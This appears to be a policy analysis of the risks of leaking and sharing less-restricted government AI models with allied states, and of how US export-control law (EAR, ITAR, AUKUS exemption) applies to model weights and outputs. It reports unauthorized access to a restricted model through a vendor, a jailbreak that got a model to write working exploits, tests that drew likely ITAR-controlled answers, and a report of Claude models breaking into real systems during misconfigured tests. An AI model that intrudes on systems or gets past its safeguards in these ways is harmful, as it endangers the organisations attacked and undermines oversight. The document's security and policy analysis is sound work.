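These models are easier to lose or steal than Claude Gov. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a system built to run on portable devices without a connection, so there will be many copies and no host to log requests or close an account. A small contractor is also unlikely to guard its files as well as Google does. But the EdgeRunner version that answered 69.5 per cent of the questions was only 2.8 percentage points, or about six questions out of 221, ahead of DeepSeek R1, which anyone can download. FitzGerald and colleagues also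 got answers to 95.5 per cent of the questions from a freely downloadable copy of Google's Gemma 3 12B with its refusals suppressed, which is more than the 93 per cent version answered. Someone who stole an EdgeRunner model would therefore gain some military knowledge, but the model would be hardly more willing to answer than those already public.

### The Mythos case

The clearest example of outsiders reaching a restricted model through a vendor is the unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026. Mythos was not a government model, but Anthropic had withheld it from the public because it was so good at breaking into computers, and had given about 50 organisations access for defensive work.

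A handful of people in a private Discord channel that collects information on unreleased models gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, traces their knowledge of those habits to an earlier hack of Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and reportedly helped with the access, so the address alone may not have been enough.

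The group was still using Mythos two weeks later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) broke the story on April 21. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration. It reportedly acted out of curiosity and attacked nobody. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment, and said it had no evidence that the problem extended beyond that environment. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published its findings, but the live demonstration leaves little doubt that the group had access.

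David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the partner firms probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also told Fortune that China must have got in already, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the Discord group had done it.

The same trick would be much harder against a government model, because an outsider who guesses an address on a classified network still can't reach it, and GenAI.mil's users sign in with a government smart card. A contractor's employee who already has access, as in that case, would still be a risk.

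### Limits on passing access along

Named accounts tie each request to a person, but anyone who obtains an access key can use it. In July 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a staff member of the US Department of Government Efficiency had published a key to at least 52 of xAI's models on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The key still worked after the page was removed. GenAI.mil avoids this danger by not giving its users keys, but this makes the system less useful. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. This difference gives staff a reason to move work off government systems, where no administrator can see it.

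Classified networks keep most outsiders away from the model, though they did not stop Chelsea Manning or Edward Snowden from carrying documents out. Isolation also depends on whoever sets it up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that were meant to be offline. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest. A contractor preparing an isolated system for the Pentagon could make the same mistake, though these tests were not run on a classified network.

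An organization can revoke access only if it knows the access exists. Civilian agencies could cut off Claude within days because they knew who was using it and how. The Discord group kept its access for two weeks because, as far as is publicly known, Anthropic did not know about it.

Contractual bans on transfer reach furthest down the chain, because each company can impose them on the next, but they are also the easiest to ignore. An employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that the customer had received only for its own use. A subcontractor that values its Pentagon work has far more to lose than that customer did, so the ban should deter the company. It is less likely to deter an employee who expects to stay anonymous, and the integrator can identify that employee from its logs only if the requests went through a named account.

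## Extension to allied governments

Allied governments are the foreign recipients most likely to get a permissive government model with Washington's approval. They already share intelligence with the United States, and some of their officers work inside American headquarters. So far, usage terms and access have been extended to allies, but there seems to be no public record of an ally receiving the weights of a closed model that an American developer had loosened for government use.

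### Meta's permissions for Llama

The clearest documented case is Meta's Llama. Until November 2024, Meta's usage policy banned the use of these open-weight models for war or espionage. That month, Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that US defence and national security agencies and their contractors could now use them. He listed 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The Deccan Herald described this as an exception to the policy, so the ban still applied to everyone else.

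Clegg mentioned America's "closest allies" but named none. A Meta representative told Mobile World Live that agencies and contractors in the other four Five Eyes countries (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) would get the same permission, and that Meta would consider US government requests to add more countries. In September 2025, Kaplan's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. In ten months the list grew from one country to ten, plus two international organisations. NATO's institutions also employ people from member states that Meta had not named, such as Turkey and Hungary.

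The extension changed the legal position of allied governments and their contractors, but it didn't give them access to any files they couldn't already get. By August 2024 people had downloaded Meta's models more than 350 million times, and any defence ministry could have done the same. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 required users to follow the usage policy, so a British contractor that built a targeting tool on the model without an exemption would have broken the licence. A company with lawyers would want to avoid that, but the licence terms evidently didn't deter the Chinese researchers who built the military chatbot ChatBIT.

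The permissions make it easier for an ally to produce a permissive model. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, pointed out that governments can fine-tune Llama on their own secret data, run it at various levels of classification and install it on devices in the field. Scale AI had already shown how to do this with Defense Llama. In DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Dan Tadross, who ran the company's federal work, complained that commercial models kept refusing officers' questions about warfare or telling them to seek a diplomatic solution. In a demonstration, Defense Llama described Iran's tactics against coalition forces, while another commercial model refused.

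Kaplan lists both Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI among the companies that would bring Llama to the new allies. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* offers the company's existing models only in controlled US government environments, so an ally would have to commission another version. The ally could train that version on its own doctrine without needing anything from an American agency.

### What closed developers have given allies

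OpenAI's work with NATO is the best-documented case of a closed developer supplying an allied defence body. In March 2026, days after OpenAI's classified deal with the Pentagon, Sam Altman told staff that the company was considering deployment on all of NATO's classified networks. A spokeswoman later said he had misspoken and meant NATO's unclassified networks, according to Yim of Reuters.

By November NATO was a heavy user of OpenAI's models. Zorz (2026) reported in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* that the alliance's Communications and Information Agency gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. France's cyber agency, national agencies in Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry also have access through the same programme, Daybreak. Much of the work is plainly defensive. Poland's computer emergency team, for example,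 used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's network equipment, and MikroTik fixed them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* refers to "advanced cybersecurity models" without specifying how much they refuse. The company's access levels in May 2026, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out, give some idea of the possibilities:

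| Version | What OpenAI loosened | Response to the example request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing | Would not write an exploit for a published software flaw |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Filters, for vetted defenders | Wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Training as well, for a smaller group | Ran it against a live test server |

NATO probably has the middle version or a more permissive one, since the standard version blocks some of the work Daybreak is meant to support. At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026, participants used Daybreak to build and test AI agents for cyber operations. Crossed Swords trains people to attack networks as well as defend them, so some participants may have had the most permissive version.

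If so, allies already have permissive government models, at least for cyber work. But OpenAI also offers these versions to private security companies, so it didn't loosen them specially for governments. Customers get only access to the models, which OpenAI can monitor and withdraw. Monitoring may be difficult at NATO's scale. The alliance used 300 billion tokens in its busiest month, counting prompts and answers. Someone copying a billion tokens to train another model would account for only a third of 1 per cent of that month's traffic.

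Anthropic built Claude Gov "exclusively for U.S. national security customers", but some allies have had access to its restricted Mythos model. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including the UK, could evaluate it. The US agencies testing Mythos were interested in espionage as well as defence. In July, *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic and the Trump administration were continuing a programme meant to bring in 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

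*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable, the version it sells to the public, as stronger than those on Mythos. An allied agency with Mythos therefore has fewer restrictions than the public does, even though Mythos is not a government model. Allied access has not been dependable. In October, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cited reports in The Telegraph that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and was reversing the decision.

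Palantir and Google have also sold AI systems to allied defence bodies. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Palantir's Maven for its operational headquarters, and in September Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir on military planning and targeting. In November 2025 NATO hired Google to supply an isolated cloud for a training and analysis centre. Such clouds run on the customer's premises and Google sells Gemini for them, so a copy of the model's weights could end up at a NATO site. None of the announcements indicated that the models would refuse less than usual. Less is public about Australia and Canada, but Amazon is building a top secret cloud for Australia's intelligence agencies, and its American secret cloud hosted Claude.

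Allied officers might also use a permissive model on an American network. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May 2026 to deploy their models on the Pentagon's classified networks. British, Australian and Canadian officers on exchange at American commands can use parts of some of these networks, but it is not publicly known whether they can use the models. An agreement between two intelligence agencies to share a model would probably be secret too, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no such agreement exists.

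### Release markings and originator control

Intelligence agencies have rules for giving allies secret documents without losing control of them. An American agency marks a secret report to show which countries may receive it. NOFORN means no foreigners, REL TO USA, GBR means Britain may have it, and REL TO USA, FVEY opens it to all the Five Eyes. Each paragraph carries its own marking. If an ally needs the substance of a report but not the details of the source, the author can add a shorter version below a "tear line", and the agency releases that version separately.

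The receiving country must then respect originator control. It may use the report, but it needs the consent of the agency that wrote it to give it to a third country or use it in court. The American marking ORCON applies a strict form of this rule within the US government as well. ORCON also covers extracts, so a recipient needs permission to copy a paragraph into a new report.

These rules depend on the recipient's cooperation, and they have failed in several ways. After the September 2001 attacks, Canada's federal police gave American agencies an entire investigation database without attaching the usual restrictions. A Canadian public inquiry found in 2006 that the Americans had very likely relied on Canadian information when they sent Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. In 2010 an English court published seven paragraphs summarising American intelligence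 about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, although the British government had argued that publication would breach originator control.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence officer, began selling secrets to Russia in 2007 and continued for more than four years. He took them from a network that the Five Eyes share and carried them out of his office on a memory stick. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Much of the information he could access had come from Canada's allies, who had no say in how his office supervised him.

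### Applying the rules to a model

The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. ChatGPT Mil belongs to OpenAI and runs on an unclassified portal, so the markings for secret documents don't obviously apply to it. Contracts and export law would determine which allies could have it. If an agency fine-tuned a model on secret reports, however, it would have to treat the weights as being as secret as the most sensitive report it used, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training material.

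| Rule | Document | Access to a hosted model | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only some parts | The author removes paragraphs | The host withholds some source documents | Nobody can cleanly remove what the model learned |
| No onward sharing | The recipient promises to ask first | The host controls the accounts | The recipient promises to ask first |
| Control of extracts | The originator's restrictions still apply | Saved answers need markings | Fine-tuned copies need rules of their own |
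| Withdrawal | The recipient returns its copies | The host closes the accounts | The recipient promises to delete the file |

Partial release is the hardest of these to achieve. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on 10,000 reports, 200 of them marked NOFORN. Training spreads the effect of those 200 across billions of weights, so the agency can't redact it as it would a paragraph. To share the model, it would have to repeat the training without those reports. It could avoid this by training on the 9,800 shareable reports first, saving a copy for allies, and then training an American-only version on the other 200. This would be the nearest equivalent of a tear line, but the agency has to plan it before training begins.

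A model's answers raise a similar problem. If a platform fetches three reports to answer a question, its software can give the answer the strictest marking among them. The software can't do this when the answer draws on what the model learned in training, because nobody can reliably tell which report a sentence came from. When a British analyst puts British reports into an American model, both governments could reasonably claim control over the answer.

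A permissive model creates an extra difficulty because what needs protecting may be its willingness to answer rather than a secret. A British agency could collect a few thousand of the model's answers about munitions and use them to fine-tune its own model. By the logic of the ORCON rule on extracts, the new model would remain under American control. But its weights would differ from the American model's and it might contain no American secrets, so Britain could fairly regard it as British. An agreement to share a permissive model should state who controls models trained on its answers.

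### Whether to share

The most practical argument for sharing concerns people who already work together. If an American planner has a model that answers questions about targets and the British officer at the next desk has one that refuses, the British officer will sooner or later ask the American to type in a question, which will be logged under the American's name. Giving the British officer a named account is safer than assuming this won't happen.

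Allies can also help find faults. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find jailbreaks. On cyber defence, Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that allies can benefit from the same capabilities as their adversaries if they move first.

A more political argument is that allies without access will build their own models. Britain is funding alternatives. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* describes a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, set up to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, and a March 2026 directive telling departments to prioritise British ones. Clegg, who has since left Meta, is scornful of such plans and argued in City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* that nobody sensible would train a large language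 model from scratch in Britain. He may be right about the most advanced models, but a defence ministry that only wants fewer refusals can fine-tune an open-weight model, as Scale AI did. Withholding American models therefore does little to stop allies from having permissive models, and mainly denies them more capable ones.

The main argument against sharing is that more copies mean more chances of a leak. At the rate of 16 leaks per million person-years estimated earlier for insiders with bulk access, 30 administrators at one American site have about a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking the weights over five years. If all ten countries on Meta's list, NATO and the EU each had a copy and 30 administrators, those 360 administrators would have just under a 3 per cent chance. This assumes that allied administrators leak at the American rate, and it leaves out theft by outsiders, who could choose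 the least protected of the 12 sites. If the allies could only use the American copy, no extra administrators would hold the weights.

The same contract terms would also mean different things in different countries. In March 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to prohibit domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons". If Britain signed the same text, the ban would protect only Americans in Britain. The meaning of a term such as "all lawful uses" would vary even more. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that its foreign intelligence service must respect the privacy of foreigners abroad, whereas American law gives them much weaker protection.

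The law on the use of force differs too. Britain, Canada, Australia, France and Germany have joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but the United States has not. A model tuned on Pentagon policy might recommend that a British planner use weapons Britain has outlawed. The planner would probably notice, and a British version could include British rules. But the developer would have to maintain and test a separate version for each ally, which removes some of the benefit of a common tool.

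Onward transfer is harder to control because every ally has contractors and allies of its own. For defence trade in general, the Heritage Foundation (2026) proposed that partners have export controls similar to America's, equivalent security clearances, secure ways to exchange information and robust cyber defences. These would be sensible minimum conditions for sharing a model, but Canada would have met most of them while Delisle was copying files. They would be more useful combined with limits on copying, so that one bad employee couldn't take the whole model.

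For most purposes, giving allies access to a model hosted in the United States is better than giving them a copy. British planners would get the same answers, while the Americans could log requests, close accounts and keep the number of administrators small. But Washington could also cut allies off in the middle of an operation. They have reason to worry, because a June 2026 order briefly cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

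British purchasing rules may reflect the same concern. Under *Programme Frontier*, a July 2026 plan to spend about £100 million on frontier AI, the UK Ministry of Defence prefers services hosted in the UK. It may give lower scores to products that depend on foreign hosting or control, and it says their suppliers should provide a "clear roadmap towards sovereign control or operation". For an American model, full sovereign control would mean a copy of the weights in Britain that the British could run without American permission.

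Keeping an encrypted copy in Britain would be a partial compromise. If the American developer held the keys, it could make the file much harder to copy, but it could still shut the model down by withholding them. If the ministry held the keys, it could keep the model running through a political dispute, but its administrators could decrypt and copy the weights. Requiring both parties to approve any export of the file would reduce the risk of theft by a single employee, though it would not stop an allied government that had decided to keep the model for itself.

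## What US export-control law covers

An American developer that puts a model's weights on a server in Britain is exporting them, whether it sends the file on a drive or over a network. Knowingly exporting something without a required licence is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Under current US export law, whether a model requires a licence depends on where the weights are going, who will use them and whether the model has learned military secrets, not on how much it refuses.

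Two sets of rules apply. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civil as well as military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. These items fall outside the EAR. Most goods under the EAR can go to Britain without a licence, while almost everything under ITAR needs a licence or a specific exemption.

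Both regimes can restrict who receives a model's weights and, in some cases, who can use the model. They don't stop an allied government from copying a contract term, or a developer from training its next public model on examples it wrote for a government model.

### Classification 4E091

BIS keeps a list of items that need a licence for export to some or all destinations, and each entry has a classification number. AI weights had no entry until January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created classification 4E091. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). This was about twice as many as the most advanced models had used at the time.

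Sending such weights to any country required a licence. BIS would normally refuse one unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 favoured places. Such recipients could mostly use an exception instead of a licence, provided they stored the weights in a facility that met the rule's security standards. The 18 included every country to which Meta later extended its military permissions for Llama, but not the NATO members Poland and Turkey.

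The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models that had used less computing than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. A closed model built on an open one needed a licence only if the extra training, D, was greater than both of these amounts:

2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and 25 per cent of the model's total training operations

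Fine-tuning never comes near the first limit. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so fine-tuning a trillion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about

6 × 10¹² × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²¹ operations,

which is about 4,000 times too few. Military models made from open weights, such as Scale AI's Defense Llama, would therefore have escaped the control, however freely they discussed munitions.

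The public version and a permissive version of a large closed model would both have needed a licence, because BIS used computing power as a stand-in for ability and did not consider what a model would agree to do.

### Rescinded or only unenforced

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule. Sources disagree about whether the rule still existed after that. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June 2026 order against Anthropic, treats it as rescinded in May 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing the same month, referred only to a policy of non-enforcement.

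The confusion began when Commerce published two versions of its press release, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision issued a year later, confirmed Mayer Brown's view. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that Commerce's promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

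Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new BIS rule formally rescinded most of the old one, including 4E091, on November 19, 2026. For the 18 months before that, a company that exported the weights of a large closed model without a licence was technically breaking a rule that the government had promised not to enforce.

With 4E091 gone, the EAR have no entry specifically for model weights. An unlisted item can go to most countries without a licence, so a developer could probably send an ordinary closed model to London or Paris without one. The developer would still need a licence to send the model to an embargoed country such as Iran, or to a military intelligence service in China or Russia. Software specially designed to generate or deliver "intrusion software" has its own entry, which might cover a model tuned for offensive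 hacking but probably wouldn't cover a general model that happens to be good at it.

Open weights are easier still. The EAR don't cover most published software and technology, so Meta needed no licence to let foreigners download Llama.

### The terms of ITAR

Whether a model falls under ITAR depends on a few definitions:

| Term | Meaning | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Defence article | An item or technical data on the Munitions List | Software that guides a missile |
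| Technical data | Information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, and classified information relating to one | A classified manual in a model's training material |
| Specially designed | Having properties that give a listed item its controlled performance, or being a part or software for use with one, subject to exceptions | A model built to run inside a targeting system |
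| Defence service | Helping foreigners to make, maintain or use a defence article, among other things | Tuning a model for a British missile crew |
| Public domain | Information the public can get through channels such as bookshops, libraries and published university research | A textbook on radar |

The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) classifies technical data as a defence article, so a document can need the same permission as a weapon. A company can also provide a defence service without sending any American data abroad. For example, an OpenAI engineer at a British headquarters who helped officers use a model to aim missiles could need the State Department's approval even if the model's weights never left the United States.

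A company normally decides for itself which regime covers its product. If it is unsure, it can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination by submitting a form that describes the product, its development, its users and similar products on sale. State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and replies in writing. The company should get a preliminary response within ten working days and can ask State to speed up the review if it has no final answer after 45 days. No determination on a large language model is publicly known.

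### One model tuned in two ways

Suppose a developer has a closed commercial model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and makes two military versions. For the first, it fine-tunes the model on 10,000 classified documents about how guided weapons find and hit their targets. For the second, it fine-tunes the model on a few thousand unclassified questions from soldiers, each paired with a full answer instead of a refusal. The second version contains no military facts that weren't already in the commercial model.

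Both versions would have needed a licence under 4E091 because the original model was over the threshold. Today the two would probably fall under different regimes.

The targeting version almost certainly falls under ITAR. It was trained on classified technical data, and its weights need the same protection as that data. Some of the training documents might not count as technical data. A list of enemy radar sites, for instance, doesn't explain how a weapon works. This would make little difference, because the Munitions List has a category for classified items that fit nowhere else. The agency that owned the secrets would also have to approve their release, whatever the State Department decided.

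The version that only refuses less is harder to classify. It isn't new technical data, because its training added no knowledge. It might still be specially designed software if the Pentagon ran it inside a targeting system on the Munitions List. The developer would then need an exception, such as the one for software with the same function and performance as a product already in production that is not on the list. The developer could argue that the commercial model has the same abilities. The State Department could reply that a model that answers questions about targets performs differently from one that refuses to.

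Another exception covers software developed for both military and civil use, but the developer must prove this with documents from the time of development. Anthropic would find that difficult with Claude Gov, which it advertised as built exclusively for US national security customers.

The second version probably falls under the EAR. No entry on the Munitions List describes a general language model, and it would be hard to argue that a low refusal rate is a military feature. If the EAR applies, the developer could send the model to Britain without a licence, though its contract with the Pentagon might well forbid it. A careful company would ask the State Department before sending it.

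The second version can write out technical data on request, so one could argue that its weights must contain some and that ITAR should cover it. The problem is that the same argument would apply to ordinary public models.

### Controlled information from public models

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, a policy group, of whether public models would produce information that ITAR controls. The group asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, about several categories of weapons and equipment on the Munitions List. An expert who had analysed such cases for the State Department helped judge the answers. Every model gave information that was likely controlled in at least one category.

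The test was a proof of concept. The group didn't build anything to check that the answers were right, and it kept the categories secret to avoid guiding imitators. The answers are only "likely" to be covered by ITAR, because only the State Department can say for certain what ITAR covers. The finding doesn't show how often models give such answers or how useful the answers are.

ITAR does not control public material, which makes up most of what models learn from, but a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. ITAR also recognises only certain channels of publication, so material on an obscure website may not qualify as public, although it would probably count as published under the EAR, which defines publication more broadly. A chatbot's answers do not become public just because anyone can use it, since the model writes each answer for one person.

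If an answer is controlled, sending it to a foreigner is an export. The foreign user is the recipient, so someone else must be the exporter. Just Security argues that it is the company that built the model and gave the user access. Civil penalties don't require intent, so the company could be liable even if the user had jailbroken the model. This reading is plausible, but neither department has issued guidance confirming it.

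If this reading of the law is correct, developers can't easily comply. An expert may need hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the answer also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Blocking every subject on both departments' lists would make a model useless to many engineers.

When a commercial model refuses to explain a missile's guidance system, it also helps its developer avoid violating the State Department's export rules. Removing that refusal from a government model for American soldiers creates little legal risk under those rules, because an answer to an American in the United States is not an export. But the same answer to an Australian officer in the same office could be one, because the rule on deemed exports treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as sending it to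 that person's country.

Developers face a similar risk in their own offices, because AI companies employ many foreign engineers, some of whom work with internal models that have few or no safeguards. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the company would log what its staff ask the model, screen the people who can use it and train them in the rules.

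### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without using any classification. The models were Fable 5, the general version of Anthropic's most capable model, and Mythos 5, the restricted version. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Anthropic then needed permission to export either model or to let any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, have it anywhere in the world.

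According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. This jailbreak in effect made a commercial model permissive for anyone who knew it. They could reportedly get the model to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* identified the company as Amazon and reported that the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

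Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included.

Lutnick gave two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was an EAR provision on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner. Lutnick also didn't explain in the letter which military intelligence uses he had in mind.

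Commerce could in theory have used 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June. That would have been awkward after promising not to enforce it. It also wouldn't have worked, because the entry covered model weights, and Anthropic's customers could use its models but didn't have the weights.

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. He wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the order, 18 days after imposing it.

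In the meantime, a customer had sued to have the order vacated. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. The Next Web (2026) reported that it filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which US sanctions law protects from certain restrictions.

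No judge ruled on these questions. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reports that Legion dropped the case once foreign users had access again. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case was about whether an agency could shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce could try the same thing again, and the next customer to sue would have no ruling from this case to rely on.

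### Whether access is an export

The main argument against the June order is that a person who only sends prompts receives nothing that Commerce controls. Harvard Law Review bases this argument on the wording of the EAR, under which a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Someone using Fable sees only its answers, not its weights, architecture or source code. In 2016, BIS itself explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because such access reveals nothing about the technology.

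BIS had taken a similar view of cloud computing for years. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. A company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

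The government would probably reply that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can distill it. Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies have distilled its models supports this argument.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to an older case, object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If the possibility of slow, imperfect extraction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a chatbot one.

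This is a good answer, although distillation may be much easier than reconstructing source code, because a company can automate it without understanding how the original model works. That is more a reason for Congress to change the law than a reason to read "release" differently.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a better argument for the government, which is that individual answers might count as technology if they contain the information someone needs to develop a controlled item. The developer clearly releases an answer to the person who asked for it, and the Law Reform Institute's tests suggest that some answers would qualify. But the June order restricted whole models, including for everyday uses such as recipes and tax returns, and Lutnick didn't identify any controlled items that the answers would help to develop.

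Commerce's November 2026 rule took a more cautious approach to remote access. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The rule requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or transfer them abroad, if the exporter knows that the data centre receiving them will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 high-end chips, at the conversion rate Perkins Coie used for the 2025 rule. The rule controls the movement of the chips and does not declare that renting them out is an export. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the government's lawyers don't want to rely on the theory behind the June letter.

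An allied officer who sends prompts to a permissive model hosted in Virginia probably isn't receiving an export of the model under the EAR, but ITAR can still apply to the model's answers. If the officer used the targeting version from the worked example, any answer that revealed how a weapon worked would be an export of technical data, even if it only appeared on a screen.

Both US export-control regimes allow companies to send and store unclassified material abroad without a licence if strong encryption protects it from end to end and the keys stay out of foreign hands. A British server could therefore store an encrypted copy of an unclassified model, which might satisfy both London and Washington. But the server would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the allowance would then probably no longer apply.

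### The AUKUS exemption

Britain and Australia have an easier route for items under ITAR. Congress ordered an exemption for the AUKUS partners in late 2023, and it took effect in September 2024 as section 126.7 of the regulations. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), published that December, made it final. A transfer needs no licence if it meets these conditions:

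- It takes place to or within the territory of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States.
- Everyone involved is a registered American exporter, a national government department of one of the three countries, or an Authorized User, which is a British or Australian organisation that the governments have vetted.
- The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.
- Its value is below the level at which State must notify Congress, and the deal doesn't involve making major military equipment abroad.
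- The exporter includes the standard statement telling the recipient not to pass the item on without permission.

By December 2025 there were more than 700 Authorized Users. The exemption also covers classified items, though both sides must still follow their governments' security rules. State separately allowed items already abroad to be moved to support the three countries' forces in the field, including through contractors who work alongside them. Canada has its own, older exemption, and New Zealand is not part of the scheme.

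The value limit for most defence articles going to Britain or Australia is $100 million, and it is lower for major equipment. This limit is awkward to apply to a model, because the first copy of the weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, while further copies cost almost nothing. The State Department tells exporters to value each shipment separately, so the contract price would probably determine whether a shipment exceeds the limit.

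Whether a model under ITAR could pass depends mostly on where it belongs on the Munitions List:

| Category | What might put a model there | Eligible for the exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| XI(b), electronic intelligence systems | Building it to analyse intercepted signals | Not if classified |
| XII, fire control and targeting | Training it on classified targeting manuals | Often, unless the manuals concern an excluded weapon |
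| XIII(b), information security and cryptography | Building it to protect military codes | Not if classified |
| XVII, other classified items | Training it on secrets that fit nowhere else | Apparently |
| XXI, items State adds case by case | A decision by State to control a new kind of model | Only if State's written decision allows it |

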